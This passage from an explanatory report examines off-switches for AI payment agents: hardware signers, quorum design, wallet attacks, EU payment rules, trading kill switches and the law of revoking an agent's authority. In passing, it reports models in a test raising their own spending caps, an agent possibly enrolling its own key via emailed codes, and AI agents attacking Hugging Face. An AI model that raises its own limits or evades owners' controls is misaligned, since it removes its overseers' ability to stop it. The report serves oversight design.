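| What happens | If every payment needs the device | If the agent spends within limits until revoked |
|---|---|---|
| The holder loses or breaks the device | Payments stop | The agent keeps spending, and nobody can revoke its authority early |
| A thief takes the device but can't unlock it | Payments stop | The agent keeps spending, and nobody can revoke its authority early |
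| A thief unlocks the device | The thief can approve any payment | The thief can also raise the agent's limits or cut it off |
| The holder is asleep | Payments wait | The agent keeps spending until the holder wakes up and notices |
| Someone coerces the holder | Payments go through if the holder gives in | The holder may have to raise the limits or leave a hijacked agent running |
| The holder dies | Payments stop, perhaps for good | The agent keeps spending until its grant expires or the account is empty |
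| An attacker compromises the maker | The device may leak its key or sign payments that nobody approved | The device may also fail to sign an order to revoke |

An expiry date still ends the agent's authority if the holder dies or loses the device, but a thief who unlocks the device can sign a new grant.

Coercion is hard to prevent with one key because the device can't detect whether its owner is acting willingly. Criminals also need to know whom to threaten, which they can learn from customer records. Ser Is It Safe's *Your Hardware Wallet's Vendor Problem* reports a data breach at a Ledger supplier in January 2026. After Ledger's customer database leaked in June 2020, criminals mailed altered devices to people listed in it.

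### What a backup costs

An owner who has written down her recovery seed can buy another signer, enter the seed words and revoke the agent's authority. If delivery takes three days, an agent with a limit of $500 a day can spend $1,500 before the signer arrives. Keeping a spare signer, which costs $69 at Ledger's lowest price, would avoid the wait. Typing the seed words into a software wallet would take only minutes but could expose her key to the agent.

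Anyone who has the written recovery words can also approve transactions, without the owner's signing device. She would notice if the device went missing, but if somebody photographed the words, her device would keep working and she might not find out until her money was gone.

Thieves have built hardware to steal recovery words. Grand (2026), in *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, took apart a genuine Ledger to which somebody had added a tiny circuit board. The board read the signals traveling from the secure element to the screen, recognized the shapes of the letters and transmitted them over the mobile network. The thief received the recovery words when the screen displayed them during setup, and the secure element never had to release a key. This attack couldn't copy a non-extractable key, because such a key has no recovery words to display.

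A non-extractable key is lost if the device is lost. If it was the only key to an ordinary blockchain account, the money is lost too. A bank or smart account can enroll a new key, but someone must first verify that the request comes from the owner. If an emailed code is enough, an agent that can read the owner's inbox can enroll its own key, much as the models in the Circle test raised their own caps. Visiting a branch is safer but slower. A report of a lost device should therefore suspend the agent at once, even on weak evidence, while enrolling a new key should require strong evidence.

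An account owner can avoid most of the problems of losing a key by enrolling two devices from the start, each with its own key, and keeping one in another building. If she loses one device, she can use the other to revoke the agent's authority and remove the missing key. But if either key can approve payments alone, a thief has two devices to target instead of one.

### Attacks on the devices

Recovery features can also weaken the device itself. Tangem, a Swiss company, sells wallet cards in sets of two or three that share one master key. An owner who forgets her password can reset it if she has two of the linked cards. In Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, the security laboratory of Tangem's rival Ledger explains how it reset a password with only one card:

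1. The researchers cut the card open and exposed the chip.
2. They compared the chip's electrical activity during a permitted reset and a refused one, to find when it checked whether recovery was under way.
3. They fired a laser pulse at the chip during that check, and it accepted a new password.

Turning off the recovery feature didn't help, because the check was still in the card's program. The equipment cost about $250,000. Once the researchers knew where and when to fire, they needed about two hours per card. The damage is visible, so a thief can't return the card unnoticed, and an owner with another card from the set may have time to move her money.

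According to The Hacker News (2026), Tangem replied that nobody has lost funds to a laser attack on any hardware wallet. It also pointed out that a card doesn't show whether it controls 50 dollars or 50 million. Not showing the amount protects a lost card found by a stranger better than one stolen from a company treasurer, because the thief may know what the treasurer's card controls.

| Disclosed | Device | What the attack needs | Fixed? |
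|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | YubiKey 5 with firmware older than 5.7 | The key itself and specialized equipment | Only in newer keys, on sale since May 2024 |
| August 2025 | Ledger Nano X with a hidden implant | A buyer who accepts an altered device | No, and Grand reports a newer version of the implant |
| April 2026 | Counterfeit Ledger Nano S Plus | A buyer who ignores or never runs Ledger's authenticity check | The check in Ledger's real app detects it |
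| June 2026 | TROPIC01 chip in the Trezor Safe 7 | The device and a laser laboratory | Not on existing devices, but a hardened chip is in production |
| July 2026 | All Tangem cards | One card and a laser laboratory | No, because the cards can't accept updates |

Ledger's laboratory also found the flaw in the Trezor chip. Trezor (2026) acknowledges that an attacker can extract some of the chip's secrets but says this doesn't expose the owner's PIN, wallet backup or funds. Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet* explains that the chip is one of three independent layers of protection.

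For most owners, a tampered or fake device is probably a greater danger than a laser attack. FinanceFeeds' *Security Researcher Reveals Counterfeit Ledger Devices Being Sold on Chinese Online Marketplace* reports that a counterfeit Ledger sold at the official price, and that the buyer discovered the fraud because the device failed the authenticity check. That check is useful only in the real app. Coin Insider's *Fake Ledger Found on Chinese Marketplace* mentions a fake Ledger app on Apple's App Store that an investigator had linked to about $9.5 million in losses.

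An attack on the maker could be worse, because one malicious firmware update could reach every customer. Ledger's technology chief, Charles Guillemet, says in *You Can't Secure an AI Agent with Software* (Bronsdon, 2026) that several employees must check and sign each firmware release on hardware devices, so nobody can publish one alone. This is the company's own account. YubiKeys and Tangem cards accept no firmware updates, which rules out malicious ones but also means their owners can't fix flaws in their firmware.

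### One key stops the agent, several restart it

An owner can depend less on one device by sharing control with other people. A quorum is the number of key-holders who must sign, written as k of n. Ledger says its product for companies can require two of three signatures, or three of five including the chief financial officer's.

Stopping an agent can require fewer signatures than restarting it. Suppose three people each hold a stop key for a smart account. Any one of them can cancel the agent's authority, but two must sign to restore it or to change the list of keys. Restarting needs the second signature because a mistaken restart could give an attacker control of the account, while a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay. If one holder dies, the other two can still restart the agent and appoint a new key-holder. If a robber threatens one holder, either of the others can stop the agent.

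Suppose each holder has a 70% chance of being reachable within ten minutes of an alarm:

- One of three: 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%
- Two of three: (3 × 0.7² × 0.3) + 0.7³ = 78.4%
- Three of three: 0.7³ = 34.3%

The same formulas give the chance of a malicious halt. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a year, the results are as follows:

| Signatures needed to stop the agent | Chance of stopping it within ten minutes | Chance that thieves can stop it |
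|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 97.3% | About 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 78.4% | About 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 34.3% | 0.0001% |

The middle column gives probabilities per emergency and the right-hand column gives them per year, so the better quorum depends on how often emergencies happen. Requiring two signatures instead of one makes a late stop 18.9 percentage points more likely in each emergency and a malicious halt about 2.9 points less likely over the year. With one emergency a year, two signatures are better only if a malicious halt costs more than six times as much as a late stop. With one every ten years, two signatures are better if a malicious halt costs more than about two-thirds as much.

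In the discussion *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, blockchain developers also disagree about this trade-off. One preferred two signatures, warning that an attacker could time a halt to harm a particular person. Another suggested letting anyone pause but requiring at least two people to resume, as in the example above.

A stolen stop key does less harm if the halt still allows safe actions. Eigen Foundation's *Technical Architecture* describes a group of eight in which any one member can pause the protocol, but the group can do nothing else. The pause in *Axient* (2026), a trading protocol design, works like exit-only permission. An agent with a similar rule could still repay a loan after a malicious halt.

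The thief may also halt the agent repeatedly. Crosschain Risk Framework recommends giving each person a separate pause key, so that the others can cancel a stolen one without changing their own. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) describes another remedy: a pause ends automatically after a deadline, and nobody can impose a new one for some time. This suits a token whose users want their money back. But if an agent has been hijacked and the key-holders are slow to investigate, the automatic expiry would restore the attacker's access, so a stop should last until the quorum lifts it.

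### When the keys fail together

The arithmetic assumes that whether one holder is reachable, or one key is stolen, doesn't affect the chances for the others. But three relatives may all be asleep at 3 a.m., or three colleagues may be on the same flight.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three holders are unreachable at once, though each is still reachable 70% of the time overall. The chance that at least one can stop the agent falls from 97.3% to 89%, quadrupling the failure rate. Thieves with two keys could restart the agent as well as stop it. If there is a 0.1% chance that a single flaw exposes all three keys, the chance that thieves obtain at least two rises from about 0.03% to 0.12%, even if the overall risk for each key is still 1%.

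Buying devices from different makers helps only if the devices don't share parts. The YubiKey flaw was in a cryptographic library from Infineon, a large chipmaker. NinjaLab, which discovered the flaw, found that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the strictest security evaluations. It also affected Infineon's TPMs, so one key-holder with a YubiKey and another using a PC's security chip could have had the same weakness. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) also lists the company's YubiHSM 2 as affected.

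Several key-holders can also fail together. According to Quantstamp's *What to Do in the First 24 Hours After a Protocol Exploit*, attackers spent six months deceiving two of the five signers at Drift, a crypto trading protocol, and took $285 million in 12 minutes on 1 April 2026. Choosing signers in different time zones would help ensure that some are awake when needed, but it wouldn't protect against a patient fraudster who contacts each of them separately.

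### Emergency pauses in practice

Many blockchain protocols, programs that run services such as lending, let chosen people pause them in an emergency. Early results were poor. The 2022 *SoK* on attacks against such protocols (not the survey on payments between agents) found that 87 of 183 attacked protocols could be paused. Of these, 51 were paused within 48 hours and only one within the first hour.

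Responses were faster in more recent cases. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 52 verified interventions. Key-holders who could act directly took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and public votes took days or weeks. But the key-holders contained only 38% by the paper's measure, so a pause within half an hour can still come too late. The councils contained 54%, but there were only nine council cases and the groups may have faced different kinds of attack, so the difference doesn't show that councils are better.

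Resolv, which issues a digital dollar, should have required more signatures to create tokens and fewer to pause its system. On 22 March 2026, a thief with one stolen key created about 80 million unbacked tokens and exchanged them for ether worth roughly $24 million. c4lvin (2026) reports in *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit* that Resolv took about three hours to pause, including an hour to collect four signatures. Inverse Finance, a lender exposed to the same token, paused its affected market within 15 minutes.

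Lowering every quorum to one would have been a mistake, because an attacker would then need only one key. StablR, another issuer, required only one of three signatures to create tokens. In May 2026 an attacker with one of those keys created about $10 million worth of tokens and obtained about $3 million, according to QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline*.

A team can have enough signers on paper and still be unable to reach them. Mezo, a blockchain network, couldn't get a critical transaction signed for several hours during an emergency. The theft behind the emergency had happened two weeks earlier, so the delay probably did little harm, but the team planned to require fewer signatures for a pause.

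A multi-signature pause can work when the signers have warning. In April 2026, someone privately reported a flaw that threatened all the funds in the Money On Chain protocol. According to Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report*, the signers paused the creation and redemption of tokens before anyone exploited the flaw, and owners could still transfer their tokens.

THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, comes closest to letting any one key stop an agent. A single operator can pause trading for about an hour. Each further operator can add or remove an hour, but can act only once every three days or so. Three votes impose a lasting halt, which then takes four votes to overturn.

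On 15 May 2026, a thief took about $10.7 million from one of the network's vaults. The operators jointly controlled each vault's key, but the thief had joined as an operator two days earlier and used a flaw in the shared signing code to rebuild a whole key. Automatic checks halted several blockchains within the hour, and 18 to 20 operators then added pauses. The money had already left, and no pause could have blocked the thief's payments directly, because the thief signed them outside the system the pauses controlled. Similarly, cancelling an agent's session key doesn't stop a thief who has the owner's key.

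The power to pause can also expire. Elem and Talmon describe a November 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer that succeeded against its older pools of money, which could no longer be paused. The team paused newer pools that were still within their pause period.

*CircuitBreaker*, from the large Ethereum staking service Lido, requires each committee that can trigger a pause to send a heartbeat, initially at least once a year, to show that it can still sign. A committee that misses its deadline loses the power to pause until Lido's token-holders vote to restore it, and the protocol keeps running in the meantime. An agent's owner could use a heartbeat with the opposite effect, so that if the key-holders miss their deadline, the agent loses its authority and their stop keys still work.

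## Bank, card and brokerage accounts

On a blockchain, a hardware signature can be a condition of payment, because the network rejects any payment without one. A bank account is an entry in the bank's own records, which the bank can change with or without a signature. When a bank asks a customer to approve a payment on a device, it is collecting evidence that the customer authorized the payment. It could accept a password or a phone call instead.

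A hardware off-switch is weaker in one respect for a bank account, because the owner has to trust the bank to refuse unsigned payments. But unlike a key, the bank can also freeze the account after a phone call, refuse a payment that looks suspicious and sometimes recover money. An owner who loses her device can get a new one by proving her identity at a branch.

The law also makes skipping the check expensive for a bank. Under PSD2, the EU's current payment directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank didn't ask for strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. Once she reports that someone is misusing her card or login, she is not liable for later unauthorized payments either. The loss bound for revocation doesn't account for these refunds, so a customer whose agent has been hijacked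 may lose less than the bound.

A refund is less likely if nobody hijacked the agent. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* describes an agent that misunderstands its user and buys a more expensive product. The user may call the charge unauthorized, while the bank and the merchant consider it valid.

### Binding an approval to an amount and a payee

Europe's strong customer authentication is the nearest thing in banking to a signature on each payment. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as a phone or card; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, she must also be made aware of the amount and the payee.

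For online payments, the rules add dynamic linking, which ties the approval to one amount and one payee. Suppose a customer wants to pay her roofer 1,800 euros. Her banking app shows her the amount and the payee, and after she confirms, it produces a code that is valid only for that payment. If an agent on her laptop changes the account number or adds a zero to the amount, the code no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment.

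Banks can also provide information that a hardware signer usually lacks. In the earlier roofer example, the device showed the owner the thief's account number but not whose account it was. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a name check on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The check would warn the owner if the name on the thief's account didn't match the roofer's, provided the warning reached her and not just her agent.

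Dynamic linking requires the bank to protect the details it displays, but the bank may display them on the customer's ordinary phone rather than a separate device. If the agent controls that phone, the protection depends on the phone's defenses, whereas a bank-issued token such as the Talisman has its own screen. A customer who gives her agent the PIN and access to the phone defeats the check, and the bank may argue that she was grossly negligent and should bear the loss.

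A harder problem arises when the customer wants the agent to choose. In *When AI Agents Pay*, Ruggle gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to book a suitable hotel in Geneva for no more than 700 francs. Ruggle writes about Swiss law, but dynamic linking has the same difficulty. The customer knows neither the hotel nor the price when she gives the instruction, so there is no payee or amount to link. The agent can find a hotel and ask her to approve the booking, but it can pay on its own only if the payment falls under an exemption.

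### Payments that need no fresh approval

PSD2's technical standard lets banks skip strong authentication for several kinds of payment.

| Exemption | Main limit | What it allows an agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | 30 euros each, until earlier ones exceed 100 euros in total or five in number | Make a few small purchases from any seller |
| Trusted payees | The customer must approve additions to the list | Pay a listed supplier, but not add a new one |
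| Repeated payments | The same amount to the same payee, after an approved first payment | Continue a fixed subscription |
| Low-risk payments | Up to 500 euros, depending on the provider's fraud rate | Make larger purchases that the provider judges safe |
| Dedicated company systems | The national authority must accept them as equally secure | Pay a company's suppliers through such a system |

The bank chooses whether to count the number of small payments or the total amount spent when deciding when the customer must approve again. An agent that buys data at one cent a request would need new approval after about five requests, or five cents, under the first method and after about 10,000 requests under the second. The exemptions are also optional, so a bank can ask for approval even when it doesn't have to.

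Another route is the merchant-initiated payment, in which a customer authorizes a merchant once and the merchant charges her later without her involvement. Reply's *Agentic checkout beyond the hype* suggests this method for agents' card purchases, with the customer's consent limited to what the agent may do. It compares this with a form of bank transfer, available in some places, in which the customer authenticates once to set limits on amount, frequency and recipient.

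The card version looks doubtful under the EU's planned rules. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that a purchase an agent makes at its customer's request isn't merchant-initiated. The compromise version in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) supports this reading, because it exempts payee-initiated payments only if they are made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". A customer who tells an agent to buy running shoes is involved in the purchase, even if she is asleep when the agent pays. According to Berryman, a standing mandate to the merchant itself would still qualify. An electricity company could therefore collect a monthly bill, but an agent couldn't use the exemption to shop around.

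A platform could instead authenticate the customer on the bank's behalf. Payment Expert (2025) reports that the platform then needs a formal agreement with the card issuer and must clearly accept liability. Without the agreement, it may be unclear who should have checked the customer, and the issuer may decline the payment.

Consent is a separate requirement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) thinks a payment provider's terms can generally let a customer consent to a series of agent payments at once. But Ashurst, another law firm, notes that under PSD2 the customer is to give consent in the form agreed with her own provider, which for a card is the issuer. Clicking "I agree" in an agent's app may therefore not be enough.

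The customer can also withdraw consent to a series of payments. Under PSD2, any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorized, so the bank would normally have to refund it. The customer doesn't need a signing device to do this, and the bank carries the risk that the revocation doesn't reach every system in time.

### What the successor rules would change

A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace much of PSD2 if the European Parliament approves it. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026. Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, and The Paypers gives 14 December as the provisional date for the full vote. Parliament can now reject or change the text only if more than half of all its members vote to do so. Most of the regulation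 would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

The text has no special rules for AI agents, but several provisions affect them. It requires strong authentication when a customer raises her spending limits, changes her contact details, or remotely orders a tokenized payment instrument, such as a substitute card number for an agent. This addresses the weakness that let models raise their own caps in the Circle test. The rule requires two authentication elements, and an emailed code could count as at most one.

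The two elements must normally come from different categories. Another change, in the Council of the European Union's text, lets a bank use two biometric checks instead, such as a face and a fingerprint, if it can show that they are independent. The bank could then meet the two-element requirement without checking that the customer has a particular device.

Banks must offer every customer at least one suitable way to authenticate free of charge, and can't require a smartphone for this unless the customer has agreed to a service that works only through mobile apps. Banks don't have to provide the device, and nothing in these articles entitles customers to use their own Ledger. If another company provides and verifies the authentication elements, the bank must have an outsourcing agreement with it. Phone makers would have to give payment companies access, on fair terms, to the hardware features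 needed for secure payments, which could help a bank build an approval app like Countersign.

Banks would also have to check payments for signs of fraud before carrying them out. They could use the customer's typical behavior, the device and its internet address, and they would have to consider signs of malware. A customer's bank would have to refund her if it couldn't show her that both it and the recipient's bank had checked the payment. These checks could catch a hijacked agent, but they could also block one that is working as intended, since an agent that pays 12 suppliers at 3 a.m. doesn't behave like its owner.

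Banks would also have to give customers a simple off-switch, a dashboard where they can see and withdraw the permissions they have given outside companies to use their accounts. Withdrawing a company's permission would end the access of any agent that reaches the account through that company, but not of an agent that uses the customer's own login.

The details, including the 30-euro limit, could still change before the rules apply. The European Banking Authority would have a year after the regulation enters into force to draft technical standards, which would cover the exemptions.

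### How payment schemes record an agent's mandate

The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026) describes agents that choose when and how to pay, and that pay within a mandate without new authorization from a person. It finds that such payments still have a small market share. For them to work, a bank needs a way to learn what the customer allowed. Freshfields (2026) advises payment providers to decide whether they are ready to accept payments from agents, how they will verify an agent, and whether they can check a payment against the payer's instructions.

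Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the customer is present, the merchant prepares a cart with the exact items and price, and she signs it. If she won't be present, she signs an intent mandate in advance that describes what she wants and can name permitted merchants and an expiry time. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present.

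The signed cart resembles approval on a hardware signer, while the intent mandate resembles a spending policy. A program can check the expiry time but can't reliably check whether a pair of shoes is "comfortable". Linklaters' *Agentic payments* raises the question of what happens when an agent does something the user didn't consider when setting it up.

AP2's original specification expected the customer to sign with a key typically held in her own device's hardware. For most people, that hardware is a chip in their phone, not a separate signing device. Whether the signature proves that the customer approved then depends on the phone's screen and controls.

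Visa and Mastercard launched their agent programs in April 2025, and both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent. The customer can set limits on the token and confirm her identity with a passkey. Some passkeys never leave a device's secure hardware, but others sync between devices through a cloud account, so using a passkey does not by itself show that the key is held in hardware. Neither program was designed around a separate signing device.

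The Mastercard scheme is now in live use. According to Ruggle, an agent made Switzerland's first authenticated agent transaction in May 2026, selecting, booking and paying for a purchase with the customer's prior consent, strong authentication and user controls.

How the customer cancels a mandate depends on what the agent holds. The card issuer or network can suspend or delete an agent's token without replacing the customer's card, after which payments with that token fail. An AP2 mandate is a signed file, and the agent can keep a copy. It lapses when it expires, but cancelling it earlier works only if whoever checks the mandate has been notified. Deleting the agent's app doesn't necessarily disable the token or send that notice.

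Payment companies don't routinely share customers' instructions to their agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for cards, is working on a way for merchants, banks and networks to see what a customer authorized an agent to do. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

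### When a payment becomes irrevocable

Cancelling a mandate doesn't cancel payments that the agent has already ordered. The table gives the usual position under EU law.

| Payment | When the customer can no longer cancel | How she may still get the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Once she has given the merchant consent to the payment | A refund from the merchant, or a dispute through the card issuer |
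| Ordinary transfer | Once the bank has received the order, or at the end of the previous business day if she chose a later date | The bank can ask the recipient's bank to return it |
| Instant transfer | Once the bank has received the order | The same request, but the money normally arrives within ten seconds |

A customer who finds a fraudulent order for next Friday can cancel it until the end of Thursday. If the agent has ordered an ordinary transfer for today, she has no right to cancel, but the bank may still be able to hold it. With an instant transfer, the recipient may have moved the money before she reaches her device. An owner who gives an agent access to her account should therefore turn off instant transfers if she can, or set a low limit on them. EU rules require banks to let customers set one.

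Card payments are often the easiest to reverse. Card networks' rules typically give the customer up to 120 days to dispute a payment, for example because the goods never arrived. But the merchant can contest the dispute, and a customer whose only complaint is that the agent chose badly has a weak claim. For a customer who would rather correct mistakes afterward than approve every purchase, a card with a low limit still offers better protection than a crypto wallet with the same limit.

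### Kill switches on trading desks

Gong notes that a trading algorithm and its risk controls usually sit inside one institution. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality". The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest.

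Trading venues need a similar function, partly to cancel orders for firms whose systems have failed. This is a useful backup for any off-switch, because an owner whose computer is down can still stop her agent's pending orders if her broker can cancel them for her. Deleting the agent's API credential might prevent new orders but leave old ones in the market.

The US market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, focuses more on prevention. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

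Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, showed why both kinds of control are needed. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened:

1. In late July 2012, Knight installed new trading code on its servers. A technician missed one of the eight, which still had an old, unused function.
2. On the morning of 1 August, before trading began, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error. Staff didn't act on them.
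3. When the market opened, customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server. It kept sending orders without recognizing that they had already been filled.
4. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This activated the old function there too and made matters worse.
5. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

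Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, or about 10 million a minute. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of two million dollars, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control. At the average rate, Knight lost two million dollars within 12 seconds, before a person could have found a signing device, so an automatic limit would have helped far more than a faster manual off-switch.

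A kill switch would still have helped after the first few minutes, but it would have cancelled only unexecuted orders. Knight would have had to sell, at a loss, the shares it had already bought. The failed repair also shows why a switch that cuts a program off is useful, since staff can use it without first diagnosing the fault.

Neither the EU rules nor the US rule requires a personal signing device. Signing every order would have been impractical here, with four million trades, but signatures could have been useful when the new code was installed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and a rule that two people must sign off on new code might have led someone to check the eighth server.

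### Payment access as a public off-switch

The switches above belong to the account's owner or bank. In September 2025, Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, proposed a switch for public authorities to use. His post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views, so the proposal isn't Bank policy.

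Denton argues that an AI agent may run on many machines in several countries, so there may be no single place to shut it down. But if it needs money to act, it probably depends on a few banks, card networks and payment companies. These firms already monitor and block payments to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws. Cutting off an agent's access to their services could work as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

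He suggests a two-tier financial system that leaves people's accounts alone and restricts those that agents control. Possible rules include:

- compulsory registration of wallets controlled by agents
- tighter management of the connections that agents use to reach financial services
- caps on the number or value of payments, or limits on their purpose
- alerts and escalation to a person when an agent's payments look unusual
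- powers prepared in advance to deny an agent service in high-risk situations

Denton says one advantage of the rules is that governments could relax them if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated. He leaves open who would be in charge. A central bank could handle threats to financial stability, and a consumer regulator could run the register, or a new authority could do both.

The two tiers depend on telling agents from people, which is difficult because an agent that uses its owner's logged-in browser looks much like the owner to the bank. Registration would therefore cover mainly people who follow the rules, and a fraudster could run an agent through an ordinary personal account. The bank could still freeze that account, but it already has the power to do so.

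Cryptocurrency is a more basic obstacle, because an agent can hold a wallet without asking a bank. Gong expects agents to gain ground first in decentralized finance (DeFi), where programs can already control accounts, because in regulated finance they must open accounts and pass identity checks. Denton acknowledges the problem but replies that most economic activity still involves the regulated system and that agents have to go through exchanges to turn crypto into ordinary money. He also expects even decentralized networks to concentrate around a few companies, such as exchanges and issuers of digital dollars.

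This answer is reasonable for an agent that has to pay rent or wages, but weaker for one that can buy computing power and data directly with crypto, since that agent may never need to convert its money. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so by breaking into computers, not by spending money, which counts against Denton's further claim that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. Restricting payments can limit what an agent buys or steals, but it is a poor substitute for controls on its other actions.

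### What the law requires of an off-switch

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state condition is relevant to a trading agent with an open loan, which may not be safe to stop abruptly. But the article doesn't require a separate device, so a button on a web page could be enough.

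Most payment agents probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for their life and health insurance, but not systems that pay bills or trade shares. The rules could therefore cover a bank's lending agent, but normally not a household's shopping agent. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

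US members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model or tool that people have lost control of, and would require companies to report incidents and preserve evidence. DW notes that the government would still rely on companies' cooperation.

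Such an order would be much broader than an owner's revocation because it could stop every agent that uses the model, including those working properly. It wouldn't by itself cancel the agents' card tokens or scheduled payments. An owner would still need her own way to end an agent's authority over her account.

Ending an agent's legal authority is a separate step from blocking its access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which its principal has given it, from ostensible authority, which other people reasonably believe it has. Revocation ends actual authority but doesn't automatically end ostensible authority. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but the man remained bound to a trader who hadn't been told and had dealt with the agent in good faith.

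Suppose an AI agent has ordered stationery for a company every week for a year, on 30 days' credit. The owner revokes the agent's authority at 15:20, and at 15:30 the agent orders 2,000 dollars of stationery. The off-switch works and no money leaves the account. But if the supplier didn't know about the revocation, the company may still owe the 2,000 dollars. The loss bound covers only payments, so it doesn't include this debt.

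The paper proposes a control system that sends each revocation to the companies dealing with the agent. A registry of AI agents would then record the revocation. The companies' contracts could state that a recorded revocation counts as notice, and their systems would refuse further orders from the agent. A company that missed the message could rely on the agent's credential only until the credential expired. The system would also record when the revocation was made and when each company received it, and the contract could say who bears any loss between those two times.

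This would shorten the risky period, but only among companies that join. According to the paper, binding anyone else would depend on legislation, and empirical validation remains an open question. A revocation on a blockchain already has a public timestamp, which could help an owner prove when she withdrew her agent's authority, though it wouldn't prove that the supplier knew about it.

Courts may not apply these old rules to AI agents in the same way. Ruggle explains that under Swiss law an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't hold authority as a human representative does. A court may still draw on the agency rules by analogy when it decides whether to treat the agent's order as the customer's own. Until that is settled, an owner who revokes an agent's authority should also tell the suppliers it deals with, starting with those that give credit.
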